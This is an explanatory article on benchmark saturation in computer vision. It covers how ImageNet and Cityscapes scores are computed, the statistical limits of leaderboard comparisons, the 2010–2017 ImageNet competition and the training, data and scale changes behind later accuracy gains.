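# Benchmark saturation: ImageNet, Cityscapes and how leaderboard scores shape AI research

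## What a benchmark score measures and what saturation means

A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that AI researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks have a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score, and researchers call the best score published so far the state of the art. ImageNet and Cityscapes are benchmarks from computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images. ImageNet tests whether a system can name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Cityscapes tests whether it can label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. On both, scores rose for years until the leading systems had very similar scores. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the highest attainable and researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

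In 1966, AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers failed to deliver on promises of this scale, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that had funded much of the work, had no agreed way to judge whether anyone had made progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces modern benchmarking to the Common Task Framework, which DARPA introduced in the late 1980s to address this problem. The agency gave laboratories a narrow problem and public data for building a solution, then tested their solutions on data they had not seen.

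### From data to ranking

A benchmark's designers usually divide its examples into three sets. A model learns from the training set as a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels people have given. Researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as a larger and a smaller network, and hold back the test set for the final score. The 2012 ImageNet dataset has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to Simonyan and Zisserman in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Cityscapes is far smaller, because carefully labelling one image took its makers more than an hour and a half. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, put 2,975 such images into the training set, 500 into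 the validation set and 1,525 into the test set. They put all the images from a city into the same set, so a model cannot raise its score by remembering streets from its training images.

For both benchmarks, the organisers publish the test images but not the labels. A team runs its model on the images and uploads the predictions to a server, which computes the score.

Benchmarks exist so that researchers can compare methods. If one laboratory reports 90% on its own photographs and another reports 80% on different ones, nobody can tell whether the first has the better method or the easier photographs. A shared test removes that doubt, but scores may still reflect differences in pre-training, which means training a model on one large dataset before adapting it to another task. Cordts and colleagues, for example, started one of their Cityscapes baselines, a detector of individual cars and people,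 from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. A team that pre-trains on more images may climb the Cityscapes leaderboard without having a better method for analysing street scenes.

Statistically, a test score is an estimate. For a model f and n test examples, the measured error is

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the reference label, and ℓ is 0 when they match and 1 when they do not. The quantity of interest is the error the model would make on average over endless new examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow the step from one to the other. The test examples must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them.

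The test set's independence from the model is the condition most easily broken. Suppose a laboratory trains fifty versions of a model and keeps whichever does best on the test set. None of the fifty trained on the test images, but the laboratory used those images to pick the winner, so part of its lead may be luck with those particular photographs. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), observe that such test-set reuse appears to invalidate the statistical guarantees of scoring on held-back data. Hiding the labels slows reuse but does not prevent it, since a team can submit again, and much of the work does not use the hidden labels at all. Simonyan and Zisserman ran most of their ImageNet experiments on the validation set, whose labels are public, in place of the test set.

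### Scoring a photograph and scoring a pixel

Each ImageNet photograph has a single label, because naming every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label is the model's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among its first five guesses. A model that guesses "apple" first and "strawberry" second for this picture is therefore wrong under top-1 but correct under top-5. Results often appear as error rates, which are 100% minus the accuracy.

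The organisers chose top-5 after finding that it ranked the entries in the same order as top-1. The rule can give odd results. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a dog photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that answers with the right breed plus tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that names two other kinds of schnauzer and the street furniture around the dog gets nothing.

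Cityscapes needs a different rule, since road and buildings fill so much of a street scene that a model could label most pixels correctly and miss nearly every pole. The benchmark therefore scores each class separately by intersection over union:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For the class "pole", true positives (TP) are the pole pixels that the model labels as pole, false positives (FP) are the non-pole pixels that it labels as pole, and false negatives (FN) are the pole pixels that it misses. The counts cover the whole test set except pixels that the annotators marked as void. The headline score, mIoU, is the mean IoU over all classes.

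An invented example shows what the mean hides. Suppose a scene has 1,000 pixels, 960 of them road and 40 of them pole. The model labels half of the pole pixels correctly and the other 20 as road, and it labels 10 road pixels as pole.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 950 | 20 | 10 | 96.9% |
| Pole | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40.0% |
| Mean (mIoU) | | | | 68.5% |

The model has labelled 97% of the pixels correctly, and its mIoU is 68.5%. Neither figure shows that it misses half of the pole. If it correctly labelled 10 more pole pixels, the IoU would rise to 60% for pole and 97.9% for road. Changing 1% of the pixels would thus raise the mean by 10.5 points, so small classes can strongly affect mIoU even though it can hide poor results on them.

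FCN-8s, an early neural network that Cordts and colleagues tested, reached a mean IoU (mIoU) of 65.3% over the 19 classes of Cityscapes, with 97.4% on road and 35.3% on trucks. With 19 classes, one extra point of mIoU could be a one-point gain in every class or a 19-point gain on trucks alone, and the difference would matter to a developer of driving systems. The organisers warn on their web page, Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite*, that IoU favours objects covering a large area of the image, so one car close to the camera can outweigh several far away. They publish a second score that corrects for this.

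### Why scores level off

When the best scores on a benchmark stop rising, the simplest explanation is that systems have mastered the task. The usual example is MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or about 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test images.

Saturation may also come from flawed labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, found errors in about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels. Above some score, the label ceiling, a model can improve only by matching mistakes or arbitrary choices in the reference labels. It can be hard to tell whether models have reached this ceiling or mastered the task. For example, some of the last 13 errors on MNIST may be on digits that even a careful reader couldn't identify with certainty.

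Scores also contain noise. A different sample of test images would have given every system a slightly different score, so gaps smaller than this variation mean little. Russakovsky and colleagues measured the variation for ImageNet by randomly resampling the 100,000 test images at least 20,000 times and rescoring each entry on every sample. In the 2014 competition, Google's network, GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.66%, and 99.9% of its rescored results lay between 6.40% and 6.92%. The runner-up's range began at 7.05%, so the order of those two is secure. The third- and fourth-place entries, with errors of 8.06% and 8.11%, had ranges that overlapped almost entirely.

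A formula gives nearly the same answer without the redrawing. The standard error of an accuracy s on n test examples is

SE(s) ≈ √( s(1 − s) / n )

and the standard error of the difference between two systems is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Two systems that each score around 90% on 500 questions need to be about 3.7 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. On 50,000 images, 0.37 points is enough. (The calculation treats the two scores as independent. Comparing the systems image by image can detect smaller gaps.) More test images do not cure everything, though. Training the same network again from a different random start also shifts its score, and the formula ignores that.

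Finally, progress may have stalled. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) distinguish a lack of better methods from a lack of interest. A shortage of methods can end suddenly, and they describe benchmarks on which scores rose sharply after a long flat stretch. A lack of interest is easy to misread, because a leaderboard that nobody submits to looks as flat as one on which everybody ties. Developers of language models have lately stopped publishing results on some older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models without a published score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on which several leading models had already passed 90%. Saturation is a likely reason, but a developer may also drop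 a test because of its cost or to make its product look better, according to the same work.

### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) builds on these distinctions to define a benchmark as saturated if its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest attainable. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. Five systems that all score about 30% on a hard exam still have room to improve. Either they share some limitation or the exam is too noisy to separate them, and a new method may spread their scores out again.

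The definition rightly leaves out human performance, since two systems can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. Nobody knows the highest attainable score on most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best score observed so far when they compute their saturation index, a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the top scores get closer together. They concede that saturation and stagnation can be hard to tell apart in practice. They also regard saturation itself as neither good nor bad. On a good test, it can mean that the systems have learned the task.

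### Two questions and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is a good test if its score still ranks systems correctly and if a gain in score reflects a gain in the ability it is meant to measure. The first can be true without the second. Suppose system A beats system B by five points on a benchmark, and both then score ten points lower on new photographs. A still leads by five points, although both benchmark scores overstated how well the systems would do on new images. If A's lead instead shrinks to a fraction of a point, the ranking is still correct, but most of the apparent gain did not carry over to the new photographs.

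Freiesleben and Zezulka break the second question into steps. A score on ImageNet's test images supports a claim about other images from the same source, then perhaps about other image benchmarks, and then perhaps about recognising objects in general. Each step needs its own evidence, and a failure at one step undermines the claims that rest on it.

The standard reason to expect benchmark scores to fail as measures is Goodhart's law, which in its popular form says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Leaderboards look like a clear case, because new methods get published largely by beating the state of the art, which leads thousands of researchers to try to raise the same score.

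In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt accepts all the usual complaints about benchmarks but points out that competition on them has still been the main way the field advanced. He thinks this worked because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when the scores do not.

Goodhart's law is better treated here as a testable hypothesis. If years of competition have made a benchmark a less useful measure, then on a new test set collected in the same way, the scores of recent leaders should drop more than those of older systems that faced less competition. The ranking should also change, and gains on the original images should not carry over to other datasets.

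## The ImageNet competition, 2010 to 2017

ImageNet has a long enough record of competition to test this hypothesis. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), and the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. The significance of that fall depends partly on how the organisers collected the images and what they counted as an error.

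### Building the database

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, wanted a set of photographs that covered most of the things people have nouns for. Her group started from WordNet, a database in which linguists had grouped English words with the same meaning into "synsets" and arranged these in a hierarchy. "Husky", for example, comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog" and, several levels up, "mammal". WordNet had about 80,000 noun synsets. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, or around 50 million in total. By comparison, PASCAL VOC, the contest that inspired ILSVRC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010.

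The group found its photographs through search engines. They searched for every synonym in each synset, then added words from the parent category, so "whippet" also became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches returned more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average, but only about one result in ten matched its synset, so people had to check them.

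The group first thought of using students to check the images. *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017), a talk given at the end of the last competition, calculates how long this would take. With 40,000 synsets, 10,000 candidate images for each, three checks per image and two images a second, one person would need about 19 years without a break. The group also considered having a program do part of the sorting, but a dataset made that way could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. They settled on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website on which people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked images for ImageNet.

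Each worker read the definition of a synset and marked the candidate images that contained the object, ignoring anything else in the picture. Workers often disagreed, especially about narrow categories, so Deng and colleagues varied the number of votes. At least ten workers voted on each image in an initial sample from each synset, and the group used these votes to estimate how likely an image was to be correct given its votes. If two workers said yes and none said no, an image of a "cat" was 97% likely to be correct, but an image of a "Burmese cat" only 83%. For the remaining images, the group collected votes until that probability reached a fixed threshold.

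The first published version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets. A separate group checked 80 randomly chosen synsets and found that an average of 99.7% of the images were correct. By April 2010 the database had grown to 14.2 million images in 21,841 synsets, less than a third of the planned number of images.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found errors in about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels, far more than a precision of 99.7% would suggest, but the two checks measured different things. The 2009 checkers confirmed that the object was somewhere in the picture, so an image could pass even if another object filled most of the frame or another category described it better. The Mechanical Turk workers never chose between categories either, but answered yes or no about one category, which a search query had already suggested.

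### The rules of the contest

For the contest, the organisers selected 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, so the list could not include both "dog" and "husky". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. Each category had 50 validation images, 100 test images and between 732 and 1,300 training images.

The organisers used the same classification images from 2012 until the last contest in 2017 (ImageNet, 2017). Scores from those years are therefore directly comparable, while those from 2010 and 2011 come from slightly different tests. The drawback was that researchers spent years choosing between models on the same 50,000 validation images. Between contests, the organisers let teams score predictions on the test set up to twice a week. In 2015, they barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year for exceeding this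 limit.

The organizers ranked entries by top-5 error so that a program would not be penalized for also naming objects that were in the picture but not labelled. The 2010 winner's first guess matched the label for 52.9% of the images, and at least one of its first five guesses matched for 71.8%.

The organisers also tried a third measure, based on the WordNet hierarchy, which penalised a program less for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a truck. Russakovsky and colleagues found that this measure also ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the contest used only top-5. But the entries in those contests were many points apart, and the measures might not have agreed on the much closer entries of later years.

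### The winning entries

ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* (2017) charts the winning error for all eight years. The table gives the figures for entries that used only the contest's training images, and the share of the previous winner's errors that each winner eliminated.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Reduction from previous year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | Hand-designed features, linear classifier |
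| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | Improved summary of hand-designed features, linear classifier |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | AlexNet, a neural network with 8 layers |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | Clarifai, an average of several refined networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | GoogLeNet, 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% | ResNet, up to 152 layers |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% | Combination of existing deep networks |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | SENet, which reweights a network's features |

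The error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but it fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and in 2015.

The winning systems in 2010 and 2011 classified images in two stages. Their designers wrote fixed rules for turning an image into a list of features, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. A linear classifier then learned from the training images how much weight to give each feature for each category. The 2011 winner, from Xerox's research centre in Europe, used Fisher vectors, which record in more detail how an image's features differ from those of a typical image.

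AlexNet learned the features as well. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built it as a convolutional neural network, in which each layer slides many small filters across its input and passes the results to the next. During training, filters in the first layer learn to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, and Krizhevsky trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards that had cost $500 each at launch.

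With so many adjustable numbers, a network can memorise its training images instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. The team countered this by training on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, and by switching off a random half of the units in some layers at each step. The basic design was much like that of LeNet, which Yann LeCun had developed in 1989 to read handwritten digits, but AlexNet was far larger, and the team had far more data and computing power to train it.

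### Why AlexNet has two scores

Histories give AlexNet's 2012 error as either 15.3% or 16.4%. Both figures are correct because the team submitted more than one entry. The organisers ranked entries that used only the contest's training images separately from entries that used outside data.

A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2% on the validation images. The team then averaged the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's data, which gave an error of 16.4% on the test set. For the other entry, they added two networks first trained on the full 2011 ImageNet release, with 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then adapted to the contest's 1,000 categories. The average of all seven had an error of 15.3%.

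The best entry from any other team had an error of 26.2%. The often-quoted lead of nearly 11 points compares that entry with the version of AlexNet that used extra data. The version without extra data led by 9.8 points, which is a fairer measure of what the method achieved. Both leads were several times larger than the improvement from 2010 to 2011.

### How the 2012 result changed the field

Other researchers adopted the method within a year. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and almost all teams did in 2014. The Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, for example, entered a system based on hand-designed features and Fisher vectors in 2012, then took second place in 2014 with a convolutional network of up to 19 layers.

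The contest also grew, from 35 entries in 2010 and 29 in 2012 to 81 in 2013, 123 in 2014 and 172 in 2016. Fei-Fei and Deng, who helped found it, listed the return of neural networks among ImageNet's "unexpected outcomes", along with the fact that relatively few researchers had used the WordNet hierarchy.

Without a large shared test like ImageNet, the argument over neural networks might have gone on for longer, though better hardware would probably have brought them to the fore eventually. Dan Cireșan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA had already won four smaller image contests in 2011 and 2012 with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards, but most of the field kept using hand-designed features. In 2011, Hinton had asked colleagues what it would take to convince them. Jitendra Malik, a prominent sceptic, suggested PASCAL VOC, and when Hinton replied that it had too few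 images, Malik proposed ImageNet. The sceptics had thus agreed to the test in advance, and it was large enough to train the kind of network that Hinton wanted to defend.

### From AlexNet to SENet

The 2013 winner, the start-up Clarifai, kept the general design of AlexNet. Its founder, Matthew Zeiler, had developed a way to display which image patterns each layer responded to, and he used it to choose better filter sizes and other settings.

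The next two winners made networks much deeper. Google's GoogLeNet had 22 layers and used modules that apply filters of several sizes side by side, after a step that uses little computation to shrink the data each filter has to process. As a result, it had about a twelfth as many adjustable parameters as AlexNet and made less than half as many errors.

Simply stacking more layers stopped working at some point. Researchers at Microsoft found that very deep networks could do worse than shallower ones even on their own training images, which meant that the training procedure was failing to find good settings. They solved this in ResNet with skip connections, which carry the input of a group of layers around those layers and add it to their output:

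output = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it. If the extra layers aren't useful, training only has to push F(x) towards zero for the input to pass through unchanged. In a plain network, the same layers would have to learn to copy their input exactly, which is hard. Hu (2018), in *Squeeze and Excitation Networks*, credits skip connections with making deeper networks effective. Microsoft's deepest network in the 2015 contest had 152 layers.

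Jie Hu, Li Shen and Gang Sun won the last contest by adding a small component to networks of this kind. Each filter in a layer produces a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. The new component averages each map to a single number. It uses these numbers to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each map, then multiplies the map by its weight. This lets the network strengthen the features that matter for a particular image and weaken the rest, with little extra computation.

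Contest scores overstate what any one of these networks could do, because the winners averaged the predictions of several. Microsoft's best single network had an error of 4.49% on the validation images, compared with 3.57% on the test set for the combination that won in 2015. The 2016 winner improved on this mostly by combining existing designs, such as versions of ResNet and Google's Inception. Averaging is a legitimate way to reduce errors, but a developer who needs quick answers on a phone or in a car may not be able to run six large networks for each image.

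### The 5.1% human baseline

In 2014 nobody knew how well people did under the contest's rules. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in Li's group, which had moved to Stanford, built a web page to find out. It showed an image beside the list of categories, and he invited visitors to beat GoogLeNet's 6.7% error rate with five guesses per image. About ten people from his laboratory had error rates of roughly 12% to 13% without putting in much effort.

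Shortly after the 2014 results came out, Karpathy (2014) described his own attempt at the task in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. He practised on 500 validation images, checking his answers as he went, and then labelled 1,500 test images. He got 76 of them wrong (5.1%), while GoogLeNet got 102 of the same images wrong (6.8%). A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%.

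The 5.1% error rate that researchers later called "human-level performance" comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who labeled 1,500 images, or 1.5% of the test set. Karpathy writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet, and that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds. By the standard error formula, his score could easily have been a percentage point higher or lower on a different sample of the same size.

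The first announcements that machines had overtaken people came in 2015. In February, Microsoft researchers reported an error of 4.94% in a paper with "surpassing human-level performance" in its title, and a Google team soon reported 4.82%. Both results were within the margin of error of Karpathy's score. ResNet's error of 3.57%, reported later that year, was clearly below it.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, by the research group AI Impacts, treats human ability as a range instead of a single number. That seems better here because practice helped so much. The 2013 winner, with 11.7% error, was about level with the less practised annotator, and the 2015 winner passed the more practised one. Karpathy thought that about 3% was an optimistic estimate of the error rate he could have achieved without careless mistakes. The winning entries did not reach that level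 until 2016. Researchers later repeated the comparison with more people and corrected labels.

Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes, with only 30 images misclassified by both. Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the errors by cause. Of Karpathy's 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and another 18 came from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely confused similar categories. It had trouble with small or thin objects, which accounted for 22 of its errors, and with photographs altered with a colour filter, which accounted for 13.

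"Superhuman" here meant that a program's five answers missed the reference label less often than those of one well-practised student choosing from the same 1,000 categories. Much of the program's advantage came from distinguishing breeds and species that most people never learn to name. The result did not show that programs understood pictures better than people. Olga Russakovsky, one of the organisers, pointed out in 2015 that people recognise many more than 1,000 kinds of object and can judge what is going on around them.

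### Why the contest ended

By 2017 the organisers considered the classification task solved. That year, 29 of the 38 competing teams had an error below 5%. The organisers announced in the programme for that summer's workshop, ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), that the 2017 competition would be the last.

The leading entries were very close but still statistically distinguishable. In ImageNet's published results, the winner had an error of 2.251% and the next three teams had 2.481%, 2.740% and 2.962%. The gap between first and second place was 0.23 percentage points, or 230 of the 100,000 test images. Its standard error is about 0.07 points, so the gap is more than three times what chance alone would typically produce. Each of the other two gaps is about three standard errors or more. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top systems are statistically tied, so by their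 definition ImageNet was close to saturation but had not reached it. The test set was large enough to detect such small gaps, but it could not show whether the winner had recognised 230 more objects or had agreed more often with doubtful labels.

Even a perfect program could have improved on the winner by only 2.25 points, but other tasks in the contest had more room for improvement. One was object detection, in which a program has to find and draw a box around every object from 200 categories. It is usually scored by mean average precision, which is higher when the program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The best score rose from 23% in 2013 to 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017.

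In their closing talk, Fei-Fei and Deng argued that the field should move from recognising objects to understanding scenes. They showed a photograph of a man weighing himself while someone behind him secretly presses a foot on the scale and others watch and laugh. A program could correctly identify "person", "scale" and "room" without understanding the joke. A higher ImageNet score would not have meant that a program understood such scenes better, because the contest did not test whether it could tell what people in a picture were doing or why.

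On 26 July 2017, the organisers handed the localisation and detection challenges to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. They also planned a contest for 2018 in which programs would classify three-dimensional objects using natural language, but it never took place.

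## What raised ImageNet scores after the competition ended

Researchers kept competing on ImageNet after the contest ended, but top-5 accuracy had little room left to improve, so they compared top-1 accuracy instead. By that measure, SENet-154, a single network built on the design that won in 2017, still got nearly one image in five wrong.

### From 81% to 91%

The table lists top-1 accuracy from that network onwards. The scores up to March 2021 come from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) and *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021). The later ones come from the papers that first reported them: *CoAtNet* (2021), *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023).

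| Date | System | Top-1 accuracy | Gain in points | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | SENet-154 | 81.3% | | Reweights a network's features |
| 2018 | AmoebaNet | 84.4% | 3.1 | 557 million parameters |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 4.0 | 130 million extra images without human labels |
| By March 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 1.8 | Better use of images without human labels |
| June 2021 | CoAtNet-7 | 90.88% | 0.7 | Mixed architecture, private Google images |
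| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 0.1 | 2.1 billion parameters, images with captions |
| February 2023 | BASIC-L with Lion | 91.1% | 0.1 | New rule for adjusting parameters in training |

Accuracy rose by 8.9 points in less than four years and then by 0.9 points in the next two. *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Stanford HAI's article on the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reports a best score of 91% in 2021 and an improvement of only 0.1 points in 2022. That is consistent with the gain from CoAtNet-7 to CoCa, about 60 of the 50,000 validation images, which is too few to rule out chance.

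*OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reports what appears to be the highest published score, 92.4%, for a network trained on images, video, audio, text and 3D data. Its 1.3-point lead over Google's 91.1% is too large to be sampling noise, but there are reasons for caution. The paper's text and tables give different scores on two other benchmarks. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a leaderboard compiled from published papers, omits the result and lists the network's successor, OmniVec2, at 89.3%. The omission alone proves little, since the leaderboard also omits Google's 91.1%. In May 2026 another leaderboard, Codesota's *ImageNet-1k* (2026), still had CoCa in first place. The 91.1% looks like the safer figure to treat as the record.

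At least one leading laboratory, Meta, still reports ImageNet accuracy. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 89.3% and calls it state of the art, although five of the scores above or in the table are higher. The discrepancy arises because Meta's researchers froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, whereas the record-holders fine-tuned, meaning they continued training the whole network on ImageNet. CoCa scored 91.0% with fine-tuning, 90.6% with a frozen network and a slightly more elaborate classifier, and 86.3% "zero-shot", matching images to category names without any training on ImageNet's labelled examples. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these methods produced it.

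Elsewhere, researchers compete less for the top ImageNet score. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) reports 72.47% for a new type of network but does not claim the state of the art, explaining that finding the best training recipe would take a great deal of effort. Meta released an ImageNet classifier for only the largest of its DINOv3 vision models, so the *CanViT* (2026) team had to train their own for five smaller ones. Outside researchers have also used ImageNet to test multimodal language models, the chatbots that accept pictures, with conflicting results. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) attributes the conflict to the test procedures. Some researchers discard answers that are not on the category list, which lowers the score, and others offer multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are too easy to rule out, which raises it.

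### The move to public labels

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that the contest made architectures "directly, objectively comparable" because every group trained on the same data and was evaluated on the same held-out test set. After the contest ended, researchers trained on whatever extra data they had and reported accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels anyone can download, instead of the test set. *The Current State of the Art in Deep Learning for Image Classification*, by Byerly, Kalganova and Ott, reviews the methods behind the 40 highest scores as ranked by Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. That ranking used the validation set.

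Public labels let anyone with a copy of a model check its score. But a team can now check its own score as often as it likes, whereas the contest's server allowed two submissions a week. A team that tunes its model on these images is reusing its test set.

Careful teams find substitutes for the safeguards lost when the competition ended. Bello and colleagues held back 2% of the training images to choose their settings and kept the validation set for the final score. Wightman and colleagues tuned on the validation images but also measured how much chance could affect the score. They trained the same network 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the images. The scores ran from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a mean of 79.72%. A team that published only its best run would therefore gain about a quarter of a point over the mean without improving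 anything, twice as much as the record rose in 2022. The seed that scored highest on the validation images did not score highest on a newer set of photographs.

Pre-training on billions of web images also risks including copies of the validation images. Yu and colleagues removed 3.6 million images from CoCa's training data that closely resembled examples in the benchmarks they used. Outsiders can't repeat that check, because Google has never released JFT, one of the two training collections.

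### Data, size, resolution and architecture

Bello and colleagues sort the improvements since AlexNet into architecture, training procedure, scale and extra data, where scale means both network size and image resolution. A paper that sets a record usually changes several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which change raised the score.

MaxViT, a Google design from 2022, is a useful exception because its developers published many versions. According to OpenCodePapers, MaxViT-B scored 86.7% on images 512 pixels wide without extra training data. Pre-training on the full ImageNet database of 14 million images raised this to 88.38%, and pre-training on JFT raised it to 88.82%. MaxViT-XL, a larger network, reached 89.53% with JFT and the same resolution. Going from 384 to 512 pixels added 0.36 points without extra data and 0.13 points with JFT. For this design, extra data added about two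 points, size added less than one, and resolution added less than half a point. Resolution matters more when the images are small. Bello and colleagues found that returns diminished beyond 320 pixels.

CoCa has about 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the 2015 winner that was for years the standard network for comparisons. But a larger network does not always score higher. Meta Pseudo Labels reached 90.2% with 480 million parameters, while a later network with 6.5 billion reached 90.1%.

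The last three systems in the table all used JFT. A university group that wanted to know whether CoAtNet-7 was a better design than its predecessors could not train it on the same images, so the group could not reproduce the score.

The most prominent new architecture of these years was the vision transformer, which Google introduced in 2020. It splits an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others, whereas each filter in a convolutional network covers a small neighbourhood. Vision transformers soon reached the top of the leaderboard, and many researchers credited the architecture. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation by gradually adding design choices from transformers to a ResNet while keeping it purely convolutional. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached 87.8% and was competitive with transformers.

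At Google DeepMind, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers made better use of very large datasets than convolutional networks did. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, they pre-trained convolutional networks on a version of JFT with about four billion images. After fine-tuning, the networks matched published results for vision transformers that had used a similar amount of computation. The best network scored 90.4%, close to the 90.45% that ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer, had scored in 2021. On ImageNet, most of the transformers' apparent advantage came from the data and computation used to train them.

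### Retraining ResNet-50

Readers of a leaderboard are most likely to overlook the training procedure, because it doesn't change the network's design. Wightman and colleagues isolated its effect by changing only how they trained ResNet-50. They used the version in the software library PyTorch, which differs from the original design in one small detail, added no extra images and tested at the original resolution of 224 pixels.

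The original 2015 training procedure gave 75.3%, PyTorch's pretrained network scores 76.1%, and the new procedure gave 80.4%. The new procedure goes through the training images 600 times instead of 90, and took 4.6 days on four graphics cards. To keep the network from memorising images that are repeated so often, the procedure randomly distorts them, blends pairs of them, or pastes a piece of one onto another. A blended picture of a dog and a car shows both, so the network is trained to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each category instead of dividing its confidence among them.

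Wightman and colleagues then applied the same procedure to other networks, without adjusting it for them.

| Network | Earlier score | Retrained score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| SENet-154 | 81.3% | 81.7% |

SENet-154's three-point lead over ResNet-152 disappears in the retrained scores. A reader who saw only the earlier scores would conclude that the 2017 architecture was much better than the 2015 one. SE-ResNet-50, which is ResNet-50 plus the component that won the 2017 contest, also loses its small advantage after retraining.

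The procedure had been tuned for ResNet-50, so the result does not show that the newer component is worthless. Under a shorter procedure from the same paper, SENet-154 beats ResNet-152 by 1.3 points. Wightman and colleagues showed the effect of tuning directly by comparing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. They put considerable effort into finding the best procedure for each network, then trained both networks with both procedures. ResNet-50 scored higher with its own procedure (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S scored higher with its own (80.4% to 79.2%). Even when two architectures are trained identically, the choice of procedure can therefore determine which one scores higher.

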